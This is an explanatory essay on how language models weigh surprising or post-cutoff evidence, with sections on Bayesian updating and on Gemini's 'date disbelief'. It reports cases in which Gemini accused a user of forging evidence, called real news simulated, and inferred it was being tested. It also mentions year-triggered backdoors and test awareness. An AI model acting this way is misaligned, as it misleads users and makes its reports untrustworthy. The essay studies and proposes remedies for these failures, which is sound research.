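Some of this behaviour is correct under Bayes' rule. A model should need stronger evidence to accept a claim that is far from a well-founded belief, and a confident model should be harder to persuade if its confidence is justified. One of Jeripity Venkata's tests provides some evidence that Llama's confidence is justified. Llama switched to the document's answer in 83 per cent of cases where its own answer had been wrong, but in only 57 per cent where it had been right. The other four models showed no significant difference.

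The behaviour that Xie and colleagues call confirmation bias is also partly reasonable. When one document supported GPT-4's memory and another contradicted it, GPT-4 kept its answer 65 per cent of the time. Two equally reliable documents that disagree cancel out, so the model should keep its prior belief.

The results are harder to defend when two documents contradict the model's memory and one supports it. If the supporting document cancels out one of the others, one contradicting document remains, which is usually enough by itself to change a model's answer. Yet GPT-4 kept its remembered answer half the time. One possible justification is that the disagreement shows that at least one document is unreliable, which should lower trust in all of them.

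The effect of order has no such justification. Llama 2 7B gave the answer it remembered 33 per cent of the time when the document supporting that answer came first and 83 per cent when it came last, although the order was no evidence of which document was true. The paragraph about plant cells also had a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not have changed any answers. Both effects are biases, and in many of the tests they were larger than the effects of distance and confidence.

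Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, measured updating more directly. For example, they compared how probable a model found "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" as a speaker's favourite author, before and after the speaker mentioned preferring social observers. They also measured how probable the model found that remark from a fan of each author. For possible answers *c*₁ and *c*₂ and evidence *x*:

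expected update = log [*P*(*x* | *c*₁) / *P*(*x* | *c*₂)]

observed update = log (odds of *c*₁ over *c*₂ after *x*) − log (odds before *x*)

By Bayes' rule, the observed and expected updates should be equal. The researchers made 6,460 such comparisons for each of several models with up to about 15 billion parameters. In the ten models with detailed results, updates went in the expected direction 64 to 76 per cent of the time. The correlation between expected and observed updates ranged from 0.48 to 0.74 and was generally higher in larger models. But the updates were too small. The slope relating observed to expected updates was between 0.30 and 0.48, where perfect updating would give 1.

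A slope of 0.48 would reduce a report's likelihood ratio from 900 to about 26. Two such independent reports would then raise the probability of an event from 1 in 10,000 to about 6 per cent, instead of the correct 99 per cent.

That calculation probably exaggerates the problem. The model's probability for a whole sentence is a noisy measure of how strong the evidence is, and noise in the expected update flattens the slope even if the model updates correctly. Imran and colleagues also found smaller slopes for sentences to which the models assigned lower probabilities. They tested only models without post-training. Their measure checks whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other, so a model could pass even if its estimates of which sources are reliable are badly wrong.

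These models appear to update too little, whereas Jeripity Venkata's accepted a single unsupported sentence almost every time. Both results can be right, because one study measured changes in probability in raw text predictors and the other recorded the answers of finished assistants, which may treat a supplied document as the material they are supposed to use. An assistant can repeat what a document says without believing it, and most conflict experiments record only what the assistant repeats.

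### Testing with true surprises

The closest evidence about true documents is encouraging but limited. ClashEval's models adopted most correct claims that contradicted their memory, and overriding retrieved evidence caused only 8.2 per cent of the errors in the BBC news test. Neither test concentrated on extraordinary events. An experiment that did would need the following:

1. **Real events after the model's cutoff.** Researchers would use reports published at the time about events that others have since confirmed. They would first ask the model about each event without documents, in several wordings, to establish what it believed.
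2. **Matching forgeries.** Each true report would need a fluent false one about an equally improbable event, with a similar source and date. Otherwise a model that believed everything would get a perfect score.
3. **A separate measure of surprise.** Forecasts made before each event could supply this. The events should range from expected to extraordinary, so that researchers can see whether false rejection rises with surprise.
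4. **Different amounts of evidence.** The model should see one report, two independent reports, or one report and a copy, sometimes alongside older pages. Kortukov and colleagues (2024), whom Sun and colleagues cite, found that models were more likely to keep a wrong answer if it appeared anywhere in the text. A report of a new minister usually names the old one.
5. **Probabilities as well as answers.** These would show whether a model had moved from near certainty to reasonable doubt. People should do the grading, and the order and wording of the material should vary.

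An easier first step would be to reanalyse ClashEval's public data. Among the questions the model answered wrongly from memory, researchers could check whether it adopted the document's correct answer less often when that answer was further from its own. This would separate the effect of an answer's distance from the effect of its being false, at least for doses, dates and scores.

A full experiment would also need many events. To reliably distinguish a false-rejection rate of 5 per cent for expected news from 10 per cent for extraordinary news, researchers would need about 435 true reports of each kind. With only 100 reports, an observed rate of 5 per cent would be compatible with a true rate from about 2 to 11 per cent.

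## Models that doubt the date or think real events are a test

In most conflict experiments, each document contradicts one fact the model learned in training. A document with a later date than expected can contradict the model's estimate of the current year, and the model may then reject everything in the document, even ordinary claims. A model shows *date disbelief* when it does not accept the current date, or events after its knowledge cutoff, as real. The best-known cases involve Google's Gemini models, and Google researchers have traced part of the cause.

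### Where a model's "now" comes from

A language model has no clock, so if the software around it doesn't supply the date, it can only infer the year from its training. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured that inference in two ways. They gave models phrases such as "In 1960 there" and recorded whether the next word was more likely to be a past verb, such as "was", or a present or future one, such as "is" or "will". The model's *tense year* is the first year for which present and future verbs are more likely than past ones. They also asked for the current year in ten ways and averaged the replies to get the model's *stated year*.

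In 13 models without post-training, the tense year was within about 10 months of the training cutoff on average. It fell before the cutoff year in eight models, in that year in four, and after it in one. The tense year depends on the text a model is trained on. In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, it moved from 2021 to 2023 between two training stages that used different collections of text.

The year a model gives as the current one becomes stable only in post-training. Before post-training, OLMo 2 1B's answers to the ten questions averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers, it gave 2023 every time. When the researchers added 200 to the years in those examples, the model gave 2223.

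The date a model treats as the present can be well before its training cutoff, because people keep writing about events for years and the last few months before the cutoff are thinly covered. In the web text from OLMo 2's first training stage, 2008 was the most common year in phrases of the form "In [year]", although the data ran to 2023. Van Adrichem and colleagues also asked the OLMo 2 models about 18 recurring facts, such as the host of the latest Olympics. Before post-training, the models gave the answer that was correct at the cutoff 4 per cent of the time, and a real but older answer 81 per cent of the time. In September 2025, the programmer Simon Willison reported that Google's commercial Nano Banana model placed December 2024 in the future, although its documented cutoff was June 2025.

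A single cutoff date also oversimplifies what a model knows. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark of questions about dated events, found that one model can have several partial cutoffs because different phases of training add different material. The cutoffs that developers declared or that models gave for themselves sometimes differed from the measured ones by months or even years.

The delay before release widens the gap between a model's training cutoff and the current date. According to *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026), Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 19 February 2026 with a cutoff of January 2025. The model was therefore about 13 months behind on its first day, compared with about two months for Claude Fable 5.1. The gap also grows as people keep using old models. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, published in November 2026, tested GPT-5, which has a reported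 cutoff of September 2024.

### Why later events look invented

In a model's training data, almost every text about events after the cutoff is a forecast, a story, a hypothetical example or a misprint, because a genuine news report from 2026 can't appear in text collected in 2025. A model could learn that reports dated 2026 are never genuine, which was true of its training data but is false once people use the model. This is an argument about the data, not an experimental finding, but it explains why even dull news can look like fiction if it is dated after the cutoff.

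A model should start its estimate of the current date from the period in which people will use it. Nobody outside Google could have used Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 2024, so the model should assign almost no probability to a member of the public writing to it that year. A document dated 2026 is an expected input.

If a model starts with the wrong year, the effect of contrary evidence depends on how common it assumes forgeries are. Suppose a model assigns a 99 per cent probability to 2024 and 1 per cent to 2026, and a user supplies news articles dated 2026. Suppose also that such articles would appear in one in ten conversations if the year were 2026, but in only one in 10,000 if it were 2024, because someone would have to forge them. The likelihood ratio is then 1,000, and the probability that it is 2026 rises to 91 per cent.

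But suppose the model assumes that developers often test it with invented future news, so that one conversation in ten would contain such articles even in 2024. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the probability stays at 1 per cent. More articles don't raise it, because a test designer could have written those too. Jaynes described the same obstacle for claims of telepathy, but here the true explanation should have had a high prior from the start.

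### Karpathy's conversation with Gemini 3

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, got access to Gemini 3 one day before its release on 18 November 2025. When he told the model the current date, it rejected the claim. He wrote on X, in a post that van Adrichem and colleagues quote, that it "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it".

BusinessGhana's reprint of a TechCrunch report, *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, gives a fuller account. The model's pre-training data apparently ended in 2024. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and Google search results, Gemini replied that he had uploaded AI-generated fakes and described "dead giveaways" in the images as supposed proof.

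Karpathy then realised he had forgotten to switch on the model's Google Search tool. Once he switched it on, Gemini confirmed the headlines he had shown it, including one about the delay of the video game *Grand Theft Auto VI*. It apologised and wrote, "My internal clock was wrong."

The "dead giveaways" are the most worrying detail. If a model finds signs of forgery in any picture with an unexpected date, whether or not the picture is forged, those signs have a likelihood ratio of 1 and are no evidence of forgery. A model that treats them as evidence counts the date's low prior twice.

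Gemini had some reason to trust its own search more than Karpathy's screenshots, because a user can forge a screenshot more easily than the results of a search that the model runs itself. A careful person who receives a strange picture would also look for the story independently. But Gemini was too certain before it searched. With the search tool off, it could have replied that its information ended in 2024 and that it had no way to check.

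### Real news treated as a fictional scenario

Search doesn't always remove the doubt. In February 2026, a user published extracts from the reasoning of Gemini 3 Pro, which had search available. Asked who led the US Department of War, Gemini correctly named Pete Hegseth. But in its reasoning, it had treated 2026 news pages that mentioned a second Trump term with JD Vance as vice-president as signs of "alternate reality or satire".

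The other extracts were similar. When the user asked which language models were the most advanced, Gemini described GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as speculative in its reasoning. When the user asked about Vance hosting an episode of Charlie Kirk's show, Gemini called the search results "almost certainly simulated" and inferred that it was being tested on invented events. The prompt gave the date as 12 February 2026 to correct the model's sense of time, but Gemini took the date as further evidence of a test.

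The user called this the strange error they saw most often from Gemini but gave no count, so the extracts don't show how often it happened. They also reported that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer eventually. The immediate harm was the time and computation Gemini spent classifying real news as hypothetical.

When the user asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, Gemini's reasoning considered whether the system clock was wrong, whether the user wanted predictions, and whether it was in a special testing mode. At one point it assumed that the user wanted a forecast presented as current news. Another, less visible risk is that a model will wrongly reject the real date, act on such an assumption, and report invented events as fact.

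A model can have these doubts and still answer accurately. Both Gemini 3 models did well in the BBC news test by Suzgun and colleagues, which stated the date in every question. Gemini 3 Pro wrongly overrode retrieved information in only about 1.3 per cent of its answers. Some of those cases may have involved doubts about the date, but Suzgun and colleagues did not categorise them that way.

### A test with 800 documents

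In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, posted on 14 June 2026, Google DeepMind's Language Model Interpretability team directly measured how often Gemini doubted the date. The team gave Gemini 800 prompts that asked it to summarise documents dated 2026. Another language model then read each response, including the reasoning, and judged whether it expressed scepticism that the year was 2026. The score was the percentage of responses that did.

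This score counts a passing doubt in the reasoning even if the summary is perfect, so it overstates how often Gemini would refuse to report an event. It also doesn't measure how often a model would accept a forged date.

The team wanted to know why removing bad examples from the fine-tuning data often fails to remove a behaviour. They fine-tuned a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pre-trained, using 10,000 prompts from the data for Olmo, an open model that didn't show the behaviour. They kept the prompts the same and varied which model had written the example answers, so any difference in the results had to come from the answers.

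Date disbelief persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the training answers, but not when Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1 wrote them, or with Olmo's original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. In random mixtures of Gemini's answers and Olmo's original ones, disbelief rose smoothly with Gemini's share.

The researchers then singled out 734 prompts for which Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. These were only about 7 per cent of the total but had a large effect.

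| Answers used for fine-tuning | Date disbelief afterwards |
|---|---|
| Gemini's for every prompt | Persisted |
| Olmo's for every prompt | Did not persist |
| Gemini's where a date came up, Olmo's elsewhere | Persisted |
| Olmo's where a date came up, Gemini's elsewhere | Did not persist |
| Gemini's, with the date prompts removed | Persisted |

Replacing Gemini's answers to the date prompts worked, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect. One explanation is that the replacements give the model examples of treating dates normally. Without those examples, it extends the habits it picks up from Gemini's other answers. Google DeepMind could not tell whether those other answers contain doubts too mild for a filter to catch or suggest a general character that includes such doubts.

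In this experiment, removing every example of a model doubting the date did not fix the problem, but training on a few hundred good answers to prompts involving dates did. The experiment used one pre-trained model and one set of prompts, so the number of answers needed elsewhere could be quite different.

### What changes when a prompt states the year

Many products put the current date in the *system prompt*, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. To test the effect of this, Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B with a system prompt that gave the year as 2023. They then replaced 2023 with each year from 1900 to 2250 and measured the stated year and the tense year again.

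The model stated the year given in the prompt 94.6 per cent of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7 per cent of the time. When the prompt gave the year as 2005, for example, the model said it was 2005 but used the past tense for years before 2020, switching to present and future verbs only at 2020. A version fine-tuned without the system prompt stated the right year 50.7 per cent of the time and used matching tenses 1.4 per cent of the time.

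The figure of 1.7 per cent is less bad for everyday use than it sounds, because most of the 351 years were decades or centuries away from the model's training data, while a chatbot usually has to adjust by one to three years. The tense year always fell between 2019 and 2030, so it could have matched at most 12 of the 351 years. A rate of 1.7 per cent means it matched six of those 12, including 2029. The system prompt therefore seems to have had some effect on tense for nearby years, though 12 years are a small sample.

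The researchers repeated the test on larger and newer models, without any special fine-tuning.

| Model | Stated year matched the prompt | Tense year matched the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Size alone didn't solve the problem. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, did worse than the 12B version on both measures. Qwen 3.5 27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, matched tense best but still missed nearly half the years.

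The two measures appear to depend on different processes inside the model. In OLMo 2 7B, the researchers found that verb tense is controlled by a single direction in the model's activations at the last token of the year in the text. Replacing its value with the value from another year changed the verb. They found no equally consistent pathway for the stated year.

Stronger interventions also failed to change both measures together. Fine-tuning on examples with altered years brought the stated year to within one year of all eight targets, but the tense year matched only one. Editing the weights that link years to tenses brought the tense year to within six years of every target, but the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023.

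A developer therefore can't assume that a model that correctly answers "What year is it?" has adjusted the rest of its behaviour. But verb tense is a habit of language and doesn't amount to a belief about the news. The study didn't test whether models whose verb tenses imply an earlier year reject more reports of later events. Its results are consistent with Gemini stating the date in its reasoning while treating it as fictional, but they don't show that the same mechanism causes both.

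### Which causes have evidence

A model with current training data would have no reason to doubt the date, but old data can't be the whole cause of these doubts. The Gemini 3 Flash experiment used the same pre-trained model throughout, with the same gap in its knowledge, and the doubts depended on which answers the model was later trained to imitate.

The evidence is strongest for those example answers, because the researchers changed them and measured the result. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the behaviour more strongly than the models trained on its answers, which suggests that some of the behaviour passes from one generation of models to the next. If a company uses an existing model to write training examples for a new one, the new model may inherit doubts about a date that is long past.

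Training on artificial tasks is another proposed cause. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks, many of which are contrived puzzles. A model might learn from them that unusual situations are usually artificial. But Gemini 3 Flash expressed doubts about the date after supervised fine-tuning alone, so it didn't need reinforcement learning of its own to acquire them.

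Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* found a similar pattern across a range of safety tests. Fine-tuned versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash scored very similarly to the released products, which had been through further training, including on how often they appeared to recognise that they were in a test. The team warned against applying this result to other model families or future versions of Gemini. Artificial tasks could still be the original source of the behaviour if they shaped an earlier model that then wrote the fine-tuning examples.

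The evidence that exposure to tests causes date disbelief is weaker. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, report that Gemini behaved worse in some alignment tests because it mistook them for tests of strategic ability. The February extracts also mention testing, but there the suspicion of a test may result from date disbelief rather than cause it. A model that is already sure it is 2024 could explain a page dated 2026 by concluding that the page is part of a test.

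In the fine-tuning experiment, the researchers also singled out 2,327 prompts for which either Gemini's answer or Olmo's mentioned that the model might be in a simulation. Swapping or removing those answers changed date disbelief no more than the team expected from those answers' share of the data. If suspicion of being in a simulation were the main source of the doubts about the date, these answers should have had at least as large an effect as the much smaller set that mentioned dates.

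Some readers of the February extracts wondered whether models doubt the date as a side effect of training against prompt injection, since many attacks try to convince a model of something strange about its situation. The idea is plausible, but it is only a guess.

### Why a suspected test is a poor reason to reject news

Even when a model correctly suspects it is being tested, it can't conclude much about whether a document is true, because test designers often use real material. The right response to Google DeepMind's 800 prompts was simply to summarise the documents. A model that infers "this is a test, so the events are invented" confuses whether it is being tested with whether the events happened.

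The possible harms also favour answering normally. Treating an invented scenario as real during a test usually harms nobody, but treating a real emergency as invented may give a user a false denial or a made-up forecast. Suppose the second error is 20 times as harmful as the first. By the earlier rule for acting on a report, the model should then answer as if the situation were real whenever the probability that it is real exceeds about 5 per cent. This applies to questions about the news, not to an agent deciding whether to obey an instruction on a suspicious page.

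Scepticism about dates has a legitimate use. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite research in which a false year triggers hidden behaviour in a model, so an attacker could have a reason to change the date. When a decision depended on the date, a well-calibrated model would check it against other evidence rather than assume that its training data gave the right answer.

Suspicion can also extend beyond dates. A reader's comment on the Google DeepMind post about the 800 prompts describes Gemini 2.5 Pro in AI Village, a project that sets AI agents long-running tasks. The model wrote that it had "irrefutable proof of a hostile, intelligent adversary" manipulating its surroundings. This is a single case with a different model, but it shows the same tendency to attribute unexpected inputs to deception.

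### Whether other models do it

Google DeepMind describes date disbelief as specific to Gemini. Its comparison included OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The user who published the February extracts, who also used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 for similar work, singled out Gemini too.

The difference may be smaller among open models. Another comment on the Google DeepMind post reports a quick test of Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. The Gemma models doubted the date, but "not much more than Qwen". The commenter didn't have the original 800 prompts and gave no figures, so the test is only a reason to doubt that the problem is unique to Google.

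These comparisons date from the first half of 2026 or cover models released by then, so they can't show whether the latest models still doubt the date. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it planned to intervene in Gemini's fine-tuning, which could have changed later versions. Releasing models sooner after their training data ends should also help, but only at first, because the data gets older while the model is in use. Claude Fable 5.1's training data will be about 15 months old by September 2027, the earliest Anthropic plans to retire the model.

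## Ways to keep defences without losing true surprises

A model's knowledge becomes more out of date the longer the model is in use, so developers need procedures that still work when that knowledge is a year old. Most of these procedures make the model less likely to reject true information, but they may also make it more likely to accept false information. Few have been tested directly.

### Search before denying

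The simplest rule is that a system must search for an event before denying it if the event could have happened after the model's knowledge cutoff. Checking this is much easier than judging whether the event is plausible. For example, the model would have to search before denying that a minister resigned this week, but it could deny from memory that Anne Frank was Goethe's mother.

The BBC news test by Suzgun and colleagues is good evidence that searching helps. The rule is also cheap, because it adds a search only when the system is about to deny something. Suppose a service answers a million questions a day and would deny an event in 1 per cent of its replies. Anthropic charges developers $10 per thousand searches, so the 10,000 extra searches would cost $100 a day, plus the cost of processing the results.

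The rule can lead a system to accept more false claims, because a search may bring in planted documents. Germain's hot dog hoax could not have fooled a model that relied on memory alone. The rule also fails if the system treats a lack of search results as proof that a claim is false, since there may be nothing to find in the first minutes after an event.

Sometimes the search tool is off, as it was when Karpathy argued with Gemini 3 about the date. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* suggests splitting a request that depends on an outside source into two steps. The developer first tells the model to verify that it can reach the source, for example the home page of the *New York Times*, and to reply "No Info" and stop if it can't. If it can, the model then answers. Google suggests this to prevent plausible inventions, but the first step could also keep a model from denying a claim it has no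 means of checking. The model still has to judge its own access, so software could instead test the connection directly and give the model the result.

### "I cannot confirm this" and "this is false"

A system that can't search should describe the limits of its information and leave open whether an event happened. Anthropic's published instructions for its consumer apps, *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, say that Claude "neither confirms nor denies" claims about events after June 2026 that it can't verify without search. If a user asks who holds an office, Claude should give its latest information, note that this may be outdated and point the user to web search. If it has no real basis for a name or figure, it should say it doesn't know. A chatbot that followed these instructions would not have told a user that the Maduro raid didn't happen.

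The rule developed over two years, as Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), an archive of earlier versions, shows.

| Prompt | Instruction on events after the cutoff |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, July 2024 | Answer as a well-informed person at the cutoff would |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, September 2024 | Never call reported events unverified or rumours |
| Claude Haiku 3.5, October 2024 | Also never imply that they are inaccurate or only alleged |
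| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, February and April 2026 | Avoid agreeing with or denying them, since Claude can't verify them if search is off |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Neither confirm nor deny those that Claude can't verify without search |

The September 2024 wording was meant to prevent false rejection. The 2026 wording also rules out agreement, which protects against a user who invents an event.

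All the 2026 versions in the table make the rule depend on search, but they don't show what Claude should do with conflicting search results. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Fable 5.1 about a tool that the published prompt doesn't mention. The model described the tool's rules and said they came from separate blocks of instructions that Anthropic doesn't publish, including one for web search and citations. Willison accepts this explanation, but it is the model's own account. Other companies' published prompts may be incomplete too. After Grok produced antisemitic replies in 2025, xAI blamed them partly on a line in its system prompt, but Willison could not find that line in xAI's published prompt history.

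Google's closest equivalent is advice to developers, and it concerns documents more than news. Google warns that Gemini 3 may revert to its training data when a prompt contradicts real-world facts. To prevent this, it offers developers a sample instruction that makes the provided text the "absolute limit of truth". A model that followed it would faithfully report a surprising document, but also a forged one. The sample also tells the model to consider any fact missing from the text "completely untruthful", and then to reply that the missing information is not available. A well-calibrated system would give that reply, but treating missing facts as false repeats the error of the fact-checkers that Wang and colleagues tested, which rejected claims they couldn't prove.

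Nobody has published a measurement of how much Anthropic's rule reduces false denials. Jeripity Venkata's experiment shows that instructions can have large effects, but its instructions were plain commands about which source to use. A rule near the end of a long prompt may have less influence.

The rule also worsens calibration. If Claude neither confirms nor denies anything after its cutoff, it gives the same reply to a claim that the Moon has split in two as to a claim that a junior minister has resigned. Claude would do better to add how surprising the event would be and what evidence should be easy to find if it were true. Readers may also take a word like "unverifiable" as a warning. A sentence such as "my information ends in June and I haven't been able to search" is probably safer, because it attributes the limitation to the system without casting doubt on the event.

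For a few events, a developer can tell the model what happened. Anthropic suspended access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Claude Opus 5's reliable knowledge ends in May, so Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) includes a notice that describes the suspension, instructs Claude not to deny it, and asks it to check for newer information when it can search. Willison (2026) reads the notice as a way to prevent incorrect answers about the controls. Marcus suspected OpenAI of making a similar manual patch after the Maduro raid. This approach should work well for a single event that the company knows users will ask about, but no company can write a notice for every coup and product recall, especially within the first hour.

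### Let dates count

The notice and the cutoff rule apply only in Claude's own apps. Anthropic supplies the current date there at the start of each conversation, but its system prompts don't apply to the API, which other companies use to build on the model. *Importance of Time Information in Gemini and Current Time Handling* (tanaikech, 2025) found that developers who used the Gemini API directly also had to include the time themselves. Supplying the date is an easy precaution, although Gemini 3 Pro sometimes treated a stated date as a sign that it was being tested.

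Dates should also affect how a system handles documents that disagree. For a claim that something has changed, the software could follow three steps:

1. Establish when the change is supposed to have happened.
2. Keep pages written before that time as background, but don't count them as evidence against the change.
3. Judge the remaining pages on their origin and quality, as if no older page existed.

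In the defence minister example, a voting defence picks the old minister. After these steps, the only remaining question is whether the two new pages are genuine. The steps apply only to claims about change. Old pages about Mount Everest's height keep their full weight, because nobody has reported an event that would make them obsolete.

This remedy risks accepting false claims, because the pages it sets aside would often have been right. A system can limit the risk by using dates only to reduce the influence of old pages, not to increase trust in new ones.

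### Hold and label unusual inputs

Deleting an input is the one response to a flag that a later stage can't correct. A safer procedure keeps the input and records why the software flagged it:

1. Store the input with its source, its time of arrival and the reason for the flag.
2. Block automatic actions that depend on it.
3. Let the model mention it, with a label such as "one source, first seen at 07:40, no second source yet".
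4. Set a time to look again, and group it with similar inputs that arrive in the meantime.
5. Record whether it proved true, and adjust trust in the source accordingly.

The best support for keeping anomalous inputs comes from physical measurements. NASA's archive of flagged ozone readings and ECMWF's Huber norm both kept outlying values that turned out to be useful. News reports don't have known error distributions, so these examples support keeping surprising reports but don't show how much weight to give them.

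Which models may read a flagged input should depend on why it was flagged. If a page is merely unusual, a model can read and summarise it. If the page appears to contain a hidden instruction, the software should keep it away from any model that can send messages or spend money, and perhaps pass it to one that can only extract the page's factual claims.

Grouping flagged inputs by event can shorten review. In the earlier hypothetical stream of 100,000 inputs, the detector flagged 720 that were new but valid. Checking them separately, at two minutes each, would take 24 hours. If they concerned only 20 events and the software grouped them correctly, a reviewer could check one from each group in 40 minutes.

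Developers can also reduce the harm from false alarms. Anthropic's safeguards on its Fable models sometimes send a flagged query to Opus 5, its next-most-capable model at the time, so the user still gets an answer. Anthropic says it tuned these safeguards conservatively and that they sometimes catch harmless requests, but trigger in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct and mistaken triggers, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. These safeguards look for dangerous requests in areas such as cybersecurity, whereas for a question about surprising news, the better fallback is to search further.

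Holding an input has two main risks. Some people who read a labelled rumour will remember the claim and forget the label, which amounts to false acceptance. The other risk is that nobody looks at the input again, which has the same effect as deleting it, so the time limit in step 4 is essential.

### Find a second source of independent origin

A held report needs independent confirmation. The system should trace each article to its origin before counting it as confirmation, using agency credits, quoted witnesses, shared wording and shared mistakes. Articles with a common origin count as one. The system can then look for an organisation with its own knowledge of the event, such as the ministry concerned or a seismological agency.

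The earlier arithmetic strongly supports requiring a second, independent source, because a second report is worth far less if it might be a copy of the first. But this requirement delays answers, and a strict version would reject every true report that has only one witness. A system should therefore need a second source to state a claim without qualification, but only one to mention it as unconfirmed.

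Lists of approved websites, which Anthropic lets developers set for Claude's searches, are a less precise defence. They keep out most planted pages, but they also exclude the village newspaper that reports a flood first. A developer could search the open web for claims and then use the approved sites to confirm them, which would preserve early warnings without treating them as established.

When a mistake could be serious, it makes sense to confirm even an ordinary claim. Anthropic had added such a rule to the Opus 5 prompt by 30 October 2026. If a user explicitly asks about an over-the-counter medicine for a child, Claude should search for the product's label and check it against an official copy, such as the one on DailyMed. If it can't find the label, it should not give a dose from memory. The user would then get the current dose even if it had changed last month and Claude remembered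 the old one. Checking the official copy guards against a wrong or altered copy, which is a more likely fault on the web than an unsafe dose on the label itself. It doesn't provide independent evidence that the dose is safe, because both texts come from the same label.

### Check the claim itself

Some claims can be settled without trusting any source. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude solved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, which has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. A filter judging the news on plausibility and track record would have had strong reason to suspect it, because mathematicians had announced failed proofs for more than a century and a system trained before November would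 have learned that the problem was open.

The proof is written in Lean, a language for mathematics that a computer can check, and outside bodies confirmed it within about a day. A Lean proof breaks an argument into small steps, and a short program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic and earlier steps. The result doesn't depend on how famous the problem is or who wrote the proof.

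In Bayesian terms, the check has a very high likelihood ratio that doesn't depend on reputation. Suppose a reader gives the announcement a prior probability of 1 in 10,000, and the kernel accepts every valid proof and, because of an undiscovered bug, one invalid proof in a million. Acceptance then raises the probability to about 99 per cent, whether the proof came from a large company or an unknown student. A second checker written by different people would raise it further. Jaynes and Bretthorst overcame disbelief in the same way when they gave doubters their software to try.

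A person still has to confirm that the computer checked the right statement. Someone could define a term misleadingly or add an assumption that makes the theorem trivial, and the kernel would accept the result. But the statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines, and Lean can list the assumptions behind a proof, so the person has far less to read than the whole proof. The check also can't show who found the proof or when, so knowing that Claude solved the problem in November 2026 depends on testimony, as with ordinary news.

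Most news is like that part of the story. A proof contains everything needed to test it, but no article contains the capture of a president. Anyone can run a proof again, while an event happens once, and people who weren't there must rely on witnesses and traces. Some of those traces can be checked:

- A digital signature can show that a statement came from the holder of a ministry's key, though not that the statement is true.
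- Seismographs in several countries can confirm an earthquake.
- Landmarks and shadows can show whether a video fits the claimed place and time.
- Published district results should add up to the announced national total.

A system could check the parts of a report that can be verified and lower its estimate of deception when they pass. Rejecting everything that can't be checked would be a mistake, because that would exclude most eyewitness accounts. A missing means of verification, such as a signature, is evidence against a report only if a genuine source would normally have supplied it. For example, the lack of a signature counts against a statement attributed to a ministry that signs all its statements.

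### A test that counts both errors

Developers need a two-sided test to tell whether any of these remedies improves judgement or just moves the threshold for belief. The test needs both surprising and ordinary claims, with true and false examples of each. As in the experiment proposed earlier for documents, the true and false surprising claims should match in topic, source and prior probability. Developers can use the ordinary claims to check whether a system handles surprising claims worse than ordinary ones, and whether a change that helps with surprising claims makes it handle ordinary ones worse.

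The test should cover the whole chatbot product, including whether it searches the web. Researchers could collect rumours while the truth is still unknown, put them to each chatbot after an hour, a day and a week, and mark the answers once the facts are established. This would avoid the bias in collections from fact-checkers. To test invented claims, they would need a private copy of the web, since planting hoaxes on the real one would be irresponsible.

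For each set, they would count how often the system called a true claim false, how often it called a false claim true, and how often it gave no verdict. They would also ask for a probability and calculate the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Suppose a chatbot gives the Maduro raid a probability of 2 per cent. The raid happened, so the chatbot scores (0.02 − 1)², or about 0.96. An uncertain chatbot that stated 50 per cent would score 0.25, so the confident denial scores nearly four times worse. If the raid had been a hoax, the denial would have scored 0.0004 and the uncertain answer still 0.25. On average, confident denial scores better than the uncertain answer only when fewer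 than 26 per cent of such claims are true. Stating the true probability always gives the best expected score, so exaggerating confidence or doubt cannot improve it.

The table applies the score to four imaginary systems.

| System | Probability for true surprises | Probability for false surprises | Brier score, true | Brier score, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies everything surprising | 2% | 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
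| Believes everything surprising | 98% | 98% | 0.0004 | 0.96 |
| Never commits itself | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Tells them apart | 80% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The system that denies everything would rank first on a test made only of false claims. With equal numbers of true and false claims, it has an average score of 0.48, while the system that tells them apart scores 0.04 (lower is better). Checking calibration also shows that the second system is underconfident, because every claim it rated 80 per cent likely was true.

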